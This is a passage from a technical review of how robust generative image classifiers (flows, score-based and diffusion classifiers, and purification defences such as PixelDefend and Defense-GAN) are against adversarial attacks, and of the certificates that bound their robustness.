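The same arithmetic makes a wrong label hard to notice. With ten classes, the correct class gets a probability of at least 99.999% if its log-likelihood is about 14 nats higher than that of every other class. (Fetaya and colleagues give the gap as about 6, which appears to be in base 10.) The log-likelihoods of real images vary by far more than that. The CIFAR-10 reject threshold lies roughly 1,000 nats beyond the average image, and a fifth of the real test images lie beyond the threshold. An image with the wrong label therefore looks about as likely as the same image with the right one. This difference is almost too small for logit detection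 to use, although the method could catch an input of 2 labelled A in the example on the line.

This argument explains the poor accuracy and the reject rules that miss wrong labels, but it less clearly explains why the attacks succeeded. The extra weight raised accuracy on clean images to 83% or 84%, so the classifier separated the classes fairly well, but changes of 0.13 still fooled it almost every time.

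### Blends of two photographs

Fetaya and colleagues also asked why the modified Boundary Attack succeeded on photographs but not on digits. The attack moves roughly along the line between two real images, so they measured the likelihood of the blends on that line:

x_α = αx₁ + (1 − α)x₀

Here x₀ and x₁ are images of different classes that the model labels correctly and accepts, and α runs from 0 to 1. A blend of a cat and a lorry is not a plausible photograph, so a good model should assign it a low likelihood.

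On MNIST, blends of two digits had lower likelihood than the digits themselves, and the reject rule accepted every blend in only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, blends of two photographs were slightly more likely on average than the photographs themselves. The rule accepted every blend in all 1,179 pairs, even though it rejected a fifth of real test images. An attacker can therefore move from one class to another without crossing a region of low likelihood under the model.

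Lower contrast probably explains part of this. Averaging two unrelated photographs halves the variance of their pixel values, and Nalisnick and colleagues had found that pulling pixels towards mid-grey raises Glow's likelihoods.

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in many ways, so Fetaya and colleagues made a dataset to isolate one difference, the complexity of the background. They replaced the black background of each MNIST digit with a greyscale CIFAR-10 picture. The digit is as easy to recognise as before, but the model now also has to capture a complicated background unrelated to the label. Blurring the backgrounds by different amounts controls how much detail the model has to capture.

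| Dataset | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.10 |
| Digits on strongly blurred backgrounds | 99% | 1.67 |
| Digits on slightly blurred backgrounds | 99% | 3.30 |
| Digits on sharp backgrounds | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 3.53 |

With sharp backgrounds, the model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but its likelihoods no longer dropped for blends, as had happened on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that detail unrelated to the class, rather than the difficulty of classification, makes the likelihood unreliable for detecting blends. The experiment tested only blends, so it supports an explanation of how attacks get past a reject rule but doesn't show that attacks would succeed on these images.

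### Invertible networks on ImageNet

In *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020) applied the design of Ardizzone and colleagues to ImageNet. They trained classifiers with different weights β on the label term. A higher β favours accuracy over a good model of the images.

They attacked 200 test images with the Carlini–Wagner method, choosing a random wrong class as the target for each. The attack succeeded on every image against every classifier in the table. The fourth column gives the average change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns give the AUROC of a two-sided likelihood test for separating attacked images from real ones, where 50% is chance. For the first of these columns they ignored the test when making the attack, and for the second they tried hard to evade it.

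| Classifier | Accuracy | Bits per dimension | Average change | AUROC, test ignored | AUROC, test evaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 67.3% | 4.34 | 0.016 | 91.7% | 75.3% |
| β = 2 | 71.7% | 6.14 | 0.014 | 77.3% | 36.8% |
| β = 8 | 74.6% | 12.35 | 0.009 | 65.0% | 37.6% |
| Label term only | 76.3% | 47.01 | 0.007 | 56.3% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | – | 0.008 | – | – |

Fooling the classifier with the best model of the images took changes about twice as large as fooling an ordinary ResNet-50. Mackowiak and colleagues note that this matches what Li and colleagues had found for aeroplanes and frogs. Evading the likelihood test as well doubled the required change again, to 0.031. These gains are real but modest, and they came with a loss of ten percentage points of accuracy. The exact ratio is uncertain because the attack used one fixed balance between keeping the change small and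 getting a wrong label, instead of tuning it for each image.

However, the generative classifiers with β at 1 or 2 gave the wrong label with almost 100% confidence on average, compared with 67% for the ResNet, even though the attack did not require high confidence.

The attacked images that evaded the test had uniformly lower contrast. The attacker's noise lowers the likelihood and the reduced contrast raises it, so the two effects can cancel and leave an image that is typical under the model. The attack exploited the same quirk that makes single-colour images so likely under Glow.

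Their formulas may explain why these classifiers are so similar to ordinary ones. In both Ardizzone's and Mackowiak's models, every class has a bell curve of the same width, so the squared terms cancel in Bayes' rule, as they did for the features that Lee and colleagues modelled. The label then comes from an ordinary linear layer and softmax applied to f(x). If a small change to the image can change f(x) a lot, an attacker doesn't need to defeat anything else. ABS differs in that no network takes the image as input.

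The cancellation also leaves the acceptance regions open. Mackowiak and colleagues observed that confidence in the target class depends on the difference between squared distances, so it is not highest near the class's centre. When they made the attack maximise this confidence, it pushed images far outside the training distribution. The changes were plainly visible, and for most settings of β the likelihood test detected nearly all of the altered images.

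### An accurate model that lost all its robustness

By 2021, one possible excuse for these failures was that the models were simply not good enough. Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021), in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, tested it with a score-based model, a type of diffusion model. A score-based model learns how to remove noise from an image. Its designers can also use it to turn an image x into pure noise along a smooth, reversible path, which gives the likelihood

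log p(x|y) = log p_T(x_T) + ∫ ∇·f(x_t, t, y) dt

Here x_t is the image at time t on the path, x_T is the noise at the end, and p_T is the known density of that noise. The function f gives the direction of movement, and the integral adds up how much f expands or contracts the space along the path. The label y affects every step of the path, so the formula does not reduce to a linear layer as it does for the flows.

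They trained a single network that takes the label as an extra input, because separate networks for the ten classes overfitted. To classify an image, they computed its likelihood under each label and chose the label with the highest. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.04%, close to the 95.42% of a comparable discriminative network. The likelihood, at 3.11 bits per dimension, was also better than that of the earlier generative classifiers.

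This result weakens the argument about the value of a label. The model was trained on likelihood alone, with no extra reward for correct labels, so the small gain in likelihood from knowing the label can be enough for a good model to learn the classes. The model also didn't have to sacrifice likelihood for accuracy.

The classifier mislabelled all 216 images that Zimmermann and colleagues attacked, both with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and with an L2 budget of 0.5, so its true robust accuracy is unlikely to be above 1.4%. They used PGD with the gradients of the full likelihood calculation, which they checked against numerical estimates. They attacked only 216 images because one forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes on a data-centre GPU. Gradient masking is not a concern here, because every attack succeeded.

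Zimmermann and colleagues then repeated the blended-image test on 500 pairs of photographs. Unlike the flow, the score-based model gave blends a lower likelihood than either source photograph. They conclude that high likelihoods for blends cannot explain the lack of robustness, since this model does not assign them and is still easy to fool.

That is right for the labels, but it doesn't show what a reject rule would have done. Fetaya and colleagues had used the blends to explain how an attack could stay above a likelihood threshold, whereas the attack on the score-based classifier faced no threshold. A rule might have caught some of the attacked images, because random noise quickly lowers an image's likelihood under this model. But blurring an image raises its likelihood even as accuracy falls, so blur might let an attacker compensate, much as low contrast did on ImageNet.

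Calculating the full likelihood is too slow for most uses, and later diffusion classifiers such as the one in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) estimate a bound on it instead.

Other types of generative model may also make too little use of the label. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) builds a classifier from a model that describes an image as a sequence of discrete tokens, from coarse to fine. They suggest Fetaya's argument as one possible reason for its weak accuracy. To address this, they fine-tune the model to make an image more likely under its own label and less likely under a wrong one. They also found that adding a little noise to an image's features changed 69% of its tokens, although the pictures decoded with and without the noise looked almost identical. The likelihood also shifted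 noticeably, so they average it over several noisy copies.

### Pixel distance and short codes

If better likelihoods don't bring robustness, something else must have protected ABS on MNIST. Zimmermann and colleagues, who include the lead author of the ABS paper, suggest that the protection came from the L2 pixel distance its scores depend on. Two images of the same digit are often close in L2 distance, but for photographs this distance agrees poorly with human perception. *Robust Perception through Analysis by Synthesis* (2018), an early version of the ABS paper, already acknowledges that all such norms are poor measures of perceptual distance.

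The MNIST results support this explanation. A nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image and uses no generative model, kept 53% accuracy at the same L2 budget where ABS kept 80%. Much of ABS's accuracy may therefore come from comparing pixels.

The radius that ABS guarantees depends on how much more closely the decoder for an image's own class can reproduce the image than any other decoder can. Eight numbers can describe the shape and slant of a handwritten 3 well enough for a close match, but they are too few to describe a frog's pose, the lighting and every leaf behind it. The frog decoder's reconstruction would then be far from the photograph, and an aeroplane decoder that happened to match the background might come just as close, which would reduce the guaranteed radius to zero.

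Lengthening the code, the obvious remedy, makes ABS easier to fool because a flexible decoder can imitate other classes. Chen and colleagues showed this with their inversion attack on ABS, and they suggest limiting the code to about as many dimensions as the data vary in.

Zimmermann and colleagues suggest the size of the latent space as another possible explanation for their result. A score-based model turns an image into noise with as many values as the image, so its latent space for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 dimensions. Flows have the same property because they are invertible. The explanation fits the pattern, including the failure of Fetaya's flow on MNIST, but the only direct evidence is from the inversion attack on two digits, where the change needed fell by 20% as the codes grew from eight numbers to 32. Even the longer codes had only about a hundredth as many dimensions as the latent space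 of a CIFAR-10 flow.

A restricted code is not enough by itself either, since Tramèr and colleagues broke the deep Bayes classifier GBZ despite its bottleneck.

None of these studies trained an ABS classifier on Fetaya's digits on photographic backgrounds, which would be a good way to test both explanations. The digits would be as easy to label as those in MNIST, but the backgrounds would dominate the pixel distances and require a longer code. If the classifier's robustness disappeared, the difficulty of recognising natural objects could not be the cause.

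## Are diffusion classifiers more robust?

The score-based classifier of Zimmermann and colleagues mislabelled every CIFAR-10 image that they attacked with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Two years later, *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* reported 75.67% robust accuracy for another diffusion-based classifier on the same dataset and with the same budget. The two classifiers estimate likelihoods differently, but their designers also attacked them differently, and the attack on the newer one has a weakness.

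### Labelling an image by predicting noise

A diffusion model learns from images with added noise. The noisy version of an image x at noise level t is

x_t = √α_t · x + σ_t ε

where ε is a list of standard normal random numbers, and α_t and σ_t set the proportions of image and noise. A neural network receives x_t, t and a label y, and predicts ε. Training reduces the squared error of this prediction.

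To classify an image, the diffusion classifier adds noise to it, runs the network once for each label, and measures the error each time. It repeats this at many noise levels and picks the label with the smallest average error. The correct label usually gives the smallest error because, for example, the label "frog" helps the network separate a frog from the noise.

In the example on the line, with input x = 1 and α_t = σ_t = 1, the best possible prediction of the noise is half the distance from the class centre to the noisy input. The table shows two noise values.

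| Noise | Noisy input | Prediction under A | Prediction under B | Squared error under A | Squared error under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |

The average error is 1.25 under A and 0.25 under B, so the label is B. Averaging over all possible noise gives the same two numbers.

These errors also give a bound on the likelihood of the input. A diffusion model generates an image from noise in many steps, so the likelihood of x under a label y is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains of noisy images that could end in x. Nobody can compute that sum, but as with a VAE, there is a lower bound on its logarithm that is easier to compute. For each chain made by adding noise to x, we divide the chain's probability under the model by its probability under the noising process and take the logarithm. The bound is the average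 of these logarithms. It is never larger than the logarithm of the average ratio, which is log p(x|y).

This bound splits into one KL divergence per step, between the ideal denoising step, which uses knowledge of x, and the network's own step. Both are normal distributions with the same spread, so the divergence depends only on the squared distance between their means. That distance is proportional to the error in the predicted noise, which gives

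log p(x|y) ≥ C − E[w_t ‖ε̂(x_t, t, y) − ε‖²]

Here ε̂ is the predicted noise, w_t is a weight for each noise level, and E is the average over noise and noise levels. C is a small constant that the classifier leaves out.

On the line, where the predictions are the best possible, the weighted errors over all noise levels total exactly 2 more for A than for B. This equals the log-odds from Bayes' rule at x = 1, so the confidence in B is again 0.88. With a trained network, the bound falls below the log-likelihood by an amount that can differ between labels. The true log-likelihoods at x = 1 are −0.92 for B and −2.92 for A. If the bound were exact for A but 2.5 too low for B, B would score −3.42 and the classifier would choose A.

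Diffusion classifiers also leave their acceptance regions open. At x = 10, the total error is 20 higher under A than under B, so the classifier labels the point B with near certainty. The errors are large under both labels, so a rule could reject the point on that basis. But on real images, *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* found that neither the bound nor the likelihood reliably distinguished CIFAR-10 images from copies with added fog or frost.

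### The robust diffusion classifier

*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* first works out how a perfect noise predictor would classify. For a finite set of images, the score of class y is

f_y(x) = −E[(α_t/σ_t²) ‖Σ sᵢ(x − xᵢ)‖²]

where the sum runs over the images xᵢ of that class. The weights sᵢ add up to 1 and are largest for the images closest to the noisy input, so the classifier favours the class whose images lie nearest. It kept 100% accuracy under attack. But "perfect" here means perfect on the test images too, so the classifier has in effect stored every test image with its label. Like the ideal classifier of Yang and colleagues, it does not show that training can produce a robust model.

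A real diffusion classifier, trained only on the training images, had a robust accuracy of 35.94% under the L∞ budget. Its noise errors on attacked images were much larger than those of the perfect predictor. The paper therefore adds a procedure called likelihood maximisation, which adjusts the image before the classifier labels it. Because the correct label is unknown, the procedure follows the gradient that reduces the network's error when it runs without a label. It takes five steps, each at one randomly chosen noise level, and changes no pixel value by more than 8/255 in total. A larger limit could allow the procedure to move the image into another class.

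The combination is the robust diffusion classifier (RDC). The table gives its results on 512 CIFAR-10 test images.

| Classifier | No attack | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% |
| Likelihood maximisation, then an ordinary network | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% |
| RDC | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% |
| Adversarial training against L∞ changes | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% |
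| Adversarial training against L2 changes | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% |

RDC does well under both budgets, whereas each adversarially trained network does best under the budget it was trained for. With 512 images, each robust accuracy has a sampling error of about two percentage points, so the lead of 4.77 points over adversarial training is suggestive but not conclusive. On 128 images from CIFAR-100, RDC's robust accuracy was 53.12%, compared with 42.67% for the best adversarially trained network. On a nine-class version of ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, RDC's lead was under two points.

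The paper also tested an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. RDC kept 89.45% accuracy, while the adversarially trained networks in the table fell to about 3% and 5%. The diffusion classifier alone stayed at exactly 93.55%. An attack that has no effect may be unsuited to the classifier, so this result is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks.

### How strong were the attacks?

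For its main results, the paper used AutoAttack, a standard combination of white-box and black-box attacks. AutoAttack needs gradients, and computing them through likelihood maximisation requires second derivatives and a lot of memory. The paper therefore used an approximation called BPDA, which runs the maximisation normally but computes the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged.

Several experiments checked this approximation. Cutting likelihood maximisation from five steps to one made the exact gradient practical to compute. Attacking with it lowered accuracy to 69.53%, compared with 69.92% for BPDA. Another attack searched for images that were both mislabelled and likely under the model, so that likelihood maximisation would not change them, but it did slightly worse than plain BPDA. Averaging the gradient over up to ten random draws made no difference on 64 images.

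The paper also tested RDC against an attack based on the feature-matching idea that had defeated deep Bayes. RDC's accuracy under this attack was 90.04%, slightly higher than on clean images. The attack did not work, so the result is poor evidence of robustness.

The researchers had modified the network to predict the noise for all ten labels at once. When they trained this version to give correct labels instead, its robust accuracy was 0%. This is a more persuasive check because it shows that the attack can succeed against a classifier with nearly the same structure and the same kind of random noise.

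The remaining doubt is about likelihood maximisation, which raises the accuracy from 35.94% to 75.67%. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) independently attacked this step, using an ordinary network as the classifier. At a budget of 4/255, half the usual size, accuracy was 69.57% under BPDA but only 40.55% under PGD with gradients computed through the step. BPDA therefore greatly overestimated the robustness in this setting.

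Wang and colleagues also counted how often the defence failed at least once in ten tries on the same image, since an attacker may be able to submit an image repeatedly. The defence labelled only 20.90% of the images attacked with PGD correctly in all ten tries. Even without an attack, it did so for only 74.61% of images.

These figures may still be too high. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025), in *DiffBreak*, found a fault in the DiffHammer code that distorts its gradients. Their paper is about diffusion models that clean images for a separate classifier.

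As of late 2026, no one seems to have published an independent adaptive attack on the complete RDC. The DiffHammer result does not directly apply to RDC, because a diffusion classifier may be harder to fool than the ordinary network that follows the same step. But the exact-gradient check on RDC used only one step of likelihood maximisation, while the full classifier uses five. If exact gradients lowered the full classifier's accuracy by five points, it would lose its lead over adversarial training.

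Other tests of diffusion classifiers do not settle whether they are more robust. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) reports 79.52% accuracy under AutoAttack for a classifier built from the image generator Stable Diffusion without further training, but AutoAttack on its own is not an adaptive attack. *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) also reports high accuracy under attack, but it took its attacks from a software library and allowed one of them only 50 queries, while the black-box attack that weakened ABS used 10,000.

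### What the certificates cover

A certificate guarantees that no change to the input within a given radius can alter the label, so the result doesn't depend on whether a tested attack was strong enough. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), several of whom had also worked on RDC, derive two kinds of certificate in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*.

The first guarantee covers the diffusion classifier without likelihood maximisation. This classifier's scores are averages of a bounded function over random noise, which limits how steeply they can change, whatever the network. Chen and colleagues calculate this limit and divide the gap between the two highest class probabilities by it. The resulting L2 radius cannot exceed 0.39, and it averaged 0.156, well below the usual perturbation budget of 0.5.

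The second kind uses randomised smoothing, a general method for certifying classifiers. It adds noise with standard deviation σ to the image thousands of times, labels every noisy copy, and outputs the most common label. If that label gets a share p₁ of the votes and the next one gets p₂, the certified L2 radius is

R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, as in the bound for the spheres. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The vote shares are estimates from samples, so in practice the method uses a cautious lower limit for p₁ and an upper limit for p₂, and the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

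Smoothing needs a classifier that can label very noisy images. An ordinary diffusion classifier bounds the likelihood of clean images only, so Chen and colleagues derive a similar bound for an image that is already noisy. In their best version, the network first estimates the clean image from the noisy one. The classifier then adds more noise to the noisy image, has the network estimate the clean image again under each label, and compares these estimates with the first. The table shows the share of 512 test images from each dataset that this method labelled correctly with a certificate of at least the given radius.

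| L2 radius | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.2% | 46.3% |
| 0.5 | 70.7% | 38.3% |
| 0.75 | 54.5% | 35.2% |
| 1.0 | 38.2% | 32.8% |

The method uses more noise for the larger radii, so no single classifier achieves all the results in a column. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy is 91.2% for the first three radii but 77.3% for the last.

These certificates do not apply to RDC itself, and they provide little evidence about its headline result. An L∞ change of 8/255 can have an L2 size of about 1.7, which is larger than every radius in the table. A radius of 1.0 covers all L∞ changes up to about 4.6/255, so the smoothed classifier is certain to keep at least 38.2% accuracy against those changes. The evidence is much stronger for the L2 budget of 0.5. The certified accuracy there is 70.7%, not far below the 76.95% that the plain diffusion classifier kept under attack,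 which suggests that diffusion classifiers can be truly robust to small L2 changes.

### Why did the score-based classifier fall to 0%?

The next table compares the three classifiers.

| | Score-based classifier | Diffusion classifier alone | RDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood estimate | Full calculation along one path | Bound from noise errors | Bound from noise errors, after moving the image |
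| Randomness | None | Random noise | Random noise and random noise levels |
| Attack gradients | Full calculation | Exact | BPDA; exact only with one step |
| Images attacked | 216 | 512 | 512 |
| Accuracy at L∞ 8/255 | 0% | 35.94% | 75.67% |
| Accuracy at L2 0.5 | 0% | 76.95% | 82.03% |

Sample size can't explain the gap, since all 216 attacks on the score-based classifier succeeded. The approximate gradients used against RDC can't explain it either, because the diffusion classifier on its own also did far better than 0% when attacked with exact gradients.

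The likelihood estimate is a more plausible cause. The score-based classifier follows one deterministic path on which each step starts from the result of the last, so a small change to the image may grow. The diffusion classifier instead averages many separate predictions, each for a freshly noised copy of the image. The first certificate's limit on how fast the scores can change comes from this averaging. In line with this explanation, using far fewer noise levels hardly affected the diffusion classifier's clean accuracy but greatly reduced its robust accuracy.

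However, averaging over noise is not enough by itself, since the network trained on labels scored 0%. Its designers suggest that learning to remove noise forces a network to use features that survive small changes. Calculating both kinds of likelihood with the same trained network would help separate the effect of the estimate from the effect of the training.

Randomness has a larger effect on likelihood maximisation. With an ordinary network doing the labelling, averaging over all noise levels at each step gave a robust accuracy of 2.34%, compared with 71.68% for one random level per step. The designers say that the random choice smooths out the weak spots an attacker would use, but it could also make BPDA less effective. RDC depends less on randomness. In a slower version that runs the network separately for each label, its robust accuracy was 73.24% when it averaged over all levels and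 80.07% when it used random ones.

### Small classifiers on frozen diffusion features

Another approach needs less compute and uses a diffusion model only to extract features. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes, 2025) adds a fixed amount of noise to an image, passes the noisy image through a diffusion model trained without labels, and takes the features from one layer. It then trains a small "head" to predict the label from these features, leaving the diffusion model unchanged. The resulting classifier is discriminative because it does not compare likelihoods.

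On CIFAR-10, one head with an attention layer had 73% clean accuracy and 56% under AutoAttack, without adversarial training. An ordinary vision transformer fell from 97.88% to 0%. On ImageNet, a linear head had 61.9% clean accuracy and 46.3% under ten-step PGD. Yagoda and colleagues present the method as an option that needs little compute and acknowledge that adversarially trained networks do better.

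The reported figures are inconsistent, which is a reason for caution. AutoAttack includes an automatic version of PGD and counts an image as correctly labelled only if every attack fails, so accuracy under AutoAttack should never be higher than under automatic PGD alone. Yet the attention head kept 56% accuracy under AutoAttack and only 44.38% under automatic PGD. The classifier adds new random noise each time it runs, which can make an attack fail by chance.

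Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, retested a similar attention head. Yagoda and colleagues had reported 46.0% accuracy for it under AutoAttack, but accuracy fell to 17.3% when Huang and colleagues averaged the attack's gradients over the random noise. They also trained a linear head on another diffusion model and kept the noise fixed during the attack. This classifier withstood very small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but it needed robust training to be competitive at the usual perturbation sizes.

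### What a prediction costs

A diffusion classifier has to run a large network many times for each image. On one consumer graphics card, *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* measured these times:

| Classifier | Seconds per CIFAR-10 image |
|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 0.01 |
| RDC, all labels in one pass | 1.43 |
| Diffusion classifier alone, one pass per label | 9.76 |
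| RDC, one pass per label | 9.86 |
| Score-based classifier | 15.78 |

At these speeds, labelling the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes under two minutes with the adversarially trained network and about four hours with the fastest RDC. Certification takes far longer, because a single image needs 10,000 noisy copies × 1,000 noise levels × 10 labels = 10⁸ network evaluations (the paper gives 10⁹).

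The amount of computation normally grows with the number of classes, which is a serious obstacle for ImageNet. Chen and colleagues reduce it by discarding unlikely labels after a rough first estimate. They also use the same noise for every label, which makes the comparison between labels less variable. They report that the two techniques together reduce computation on ImageNet 1,000-fold without weakening the certificates.

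Another remedy is to use a different generative model. The visual autoregressive classifier of Chen, Inouye and Gao computes the likelihood of an image's 680 tokens under a label in one pass. The first five levels of detail contain 55 of these tokens and are often enough to rule out most labels. On a version of ImageNet with 100 classes, the classifier came within one percentage point of a diffusion classifier's accuracy with 89 times less computation.

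### Natural shifts and human-like errors

Generative classifiers may also cope better when images change for reasons other than an attack. This is separate from robustness to attacks. The score-based classifier failed against every attack, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with ordinary corruptions such as blur, fog and noise was 76.24%, slightly above the 74.42% of a comparable discriminative network. The advantage came entirely from the noisy images. Without them, the score-based classifier scored 75.71% and the discriminative network 80.21%.

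Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, study shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. In the Waterbirds dataset, most training pictures of waterbirds have water in the background. A discriminative classifier can label these pictures correctly from the background alone, and once it does so confidently, further training on them teaches it little about what the birds look like. A generative model has to account for the whole picture, including the bird.

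They trained diffusion classifiers from scratch on four image collections and compared them with ordinary networks and with three methods designed to counter shortcuts. None of the classifiers used any knowledge of the shift. The table gives the accuracy on the shifted test data. For every collection except Camelyon17, this is the accuracy on the group of images where the classifier did worst.

| Collection | Shift | Ordinary training | Best method against shortcuts | Diffusion classifier |
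|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Unusual backgrounds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | Rare combinations, such as blond men | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue slides from a new hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | Satellite images from other regions and years | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |

The gain over the best alternative is very large on Waterbirds and negligible on CelebA. On three of the four datasets, the diffusion classifier was also more accurate on unshifted test images, so part of its advantage may come from better learning in general. The discriminative classifiers were all residual networks, so the comparison changes the network as well as the training method.

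Jaini and colleagues (2023) compared generative classifiers with people and found, according to Chen, Inouye and Gao, that diffusion classifiers rely on shape much as people do and tend to misclassify the same images. Li and colleagues caution that such findings may reflect the extra data used to train large image generators, or the fact that diffusion models are trained to remove noise.

Results for the visual autoregressive classifier give some support to the second possibility. This classifier also compares the likelihood of an image under each label, but Chen, Inouye and Gao did not find it as robust to shifts as others had reported diffusion classifiers to be.

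## Does cleaning the input with a generative model help?

Purification puts a generative model in front of an ordinary classifier. The model changes each input to look more like the training data, and the classifier labels the result. The likelihood maximisation step in the robust diffusion classifier works this way. Purification needs no retraining of the classifier and assumes nothing about the attack, but adaptive attacks have sharply lowered most of the robust accuracies that its designers reported. The best-supported results come from a variant that takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, which makes it possible to prove robustness.

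### The classifier behind the cleaner

A cleaner changes the input but leaves the classifier's decision regions as they are. In the example on the line, suppose the generator's outputs run from −4 to 4 and the cleaner replaces each input with the nearest of these outputs. The fooling input x = 10 becomes 4, and the classifier labels it B with near certainty. The 6-unit move was the best sign that something was wrong, but the classifier receives only the cleaned value. A cleaner limited to small changes leaves the input close to 10, where the classifier is just as confident.

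A cleaner can also help an attacker. Suppose the two bell curves are narrow enough that the likelihood dips between them at 0. If an attacker moves an input from 0.05 to −0.05, a cleaner that raises the likelihood will push it further left, towards the centre of A. The cleaner has its own boundary, and an attacker who knows the defence can push inputs across it.

### PixelDefend

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) first used PixelCNN to measure the likelihood of attacked CIFAR-10 images. Four attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255 all lowered the likelihood systematically, although the changes were barely visible. Random noise of the same size also lowered it but reduced the classifier's accuracy only from 92% to 87%, so a low likelihood does not imply a wrong label. None of the attacks tried to keep the likelihood high. Song and colleagues note that PixelCNN detects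 changes that lower the likelihood much more easily than changes that raise it.

An ideal cleaner of this type would find the most likely image within a small box around the input. For CIFAR-10, the box lets each colour value change by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Finding that image is intractable, and a standard gradient method usually lowered the likelihood. PixelDefend instead goes through the image once, row by row. For each colour value, PixelCNN computes the probability of each of the 256 levels given the values already cleaned, and PixelDefend picks the most probable level inside the box.

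With an attack budget of 8/255, an ordinary residual network behind PixelDefend kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attack tried, compared with 0% without PixelDefend. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the cleaner and classifier together, but the gradients vanished as they passed back through the long chain of pixel predictions, and the attack left the images unchanged. They took this as evidence that successful attacks are hard to find, but it was a weak test of the defense because the attack never altered its input.

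Athalye and colleagues attacked PixelDefend using BPDA, which approximates gradients by treating the cleaner as if it left the image unchanged. This reduced accuracy under attack from 46% to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make the network more robust.

### Defense-GAN and Cowboy

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns a latent code into an image, against a discriminator, which scores how real an image looks. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses the generator G to clean the classifier's input. For an input x, it searches for the code z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖² and passes G(z) to the classifier. The search takes 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting codes. ABS runs a similar search with a separate decoder for each digit, whereas Defense-GAN uses one generator for all the digits and an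 ordinary network to assign the label.

On MNIST, Samangouei and colleagues reported accuracies between 91.6% and 98.9% for four classifiers under three white-box attacks. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, a single-step white-box attack left one classifier at 98.8% accuracy, but the same kind of attack transferred from a substitute network lowered its accuracy to 91.4%, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. Samangouei and colleagues considered it an advantage that an attacker would have to trace gradients through all 200 search steps.

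Athalye and colleagues avoided the search steps by looking for adversarial images among the generator's own outputs. They minimised

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · loss(G(z))

over the code z, where the loss is low if the classifier mislabels the image and c sets the balance between the two terms. This found a mislabelled image every time, with an average L2 change of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the same network without a defence. A perfect cleaner would return these images unchanged, because the generator can produce them exactly.

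The real Defense-GAN withstood this attack because its imperfect search often moved the images elsewhere. BPDA then lowered its accuracy to 55%. The changes had an L2 norm of up to about 4, which is large for MNIST, so the figure doesn't show how well the defence works against small changes.

Santhanam and Grnarova (2018), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN*, add the discriminator D to the search. Their method, Cowboy, minimises

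‖G(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − log D(G(z))

The first term keeps the cleaned image close to the input, and the second favours images that the discriminator scores as real. A larger σ gives more weight to the second term. Cowboy also uses the discriminator to detect attacks, because attacked images got lower scores than real ones on four datasets.

A GAN's discriminator is itself a discriminative classifier, with the classes "real" and "generated". When Santhanam and Grnarova trained a GAN on points drawn from two Gaussian distributions in a plane, its discriminator gave high scores to areas with neither real nor generated examples. With an image GAN, an attacker could look for images in such areas.

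Cleaning with Cowboy raised accuracy under PGD from 6% to 53% on CIFAR-10 and from 2% to 81% on MNIST. Under the basic iterative method, which is nearly the same attack, MNIST accuracy reached only 15% after cleaning. All the attacks targeted only the classifier. There seem to be no published results for Cowboy under an adaptive attack. The attack on Defense-GAN's generator should work on Cowboy too, with one extra term for the discriminator.

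### Bridges between the classes

*On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (Jang, Jha and Jha) gives a reason why a generator may produce images that belong to no class. Suppose every example of A on the line is at −1 and every example of B is at +1. The generator is a continuous function whose latent codes come from a single bell curve. If one code produces −1 and another produces +1, the codes between them must produce every value in between. The generator can therefore output both 0.05 and −0.05, so a cleaner that replaces each input with the generator's nearest output leaves both values unchanged.

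Their theorem extends this to many dimensions. It applies when the data form several pieces that are far enough apart, and the latent distribution is a mixture of fewer bell curves than there are pieces. Then, for a suitable threshold, the region where the generator's density exceeds that threshold can't have the same number of pieces as the data. Some points must be likely under the generator but unlikely under the true distribution, and these points can form bridges between the classes.

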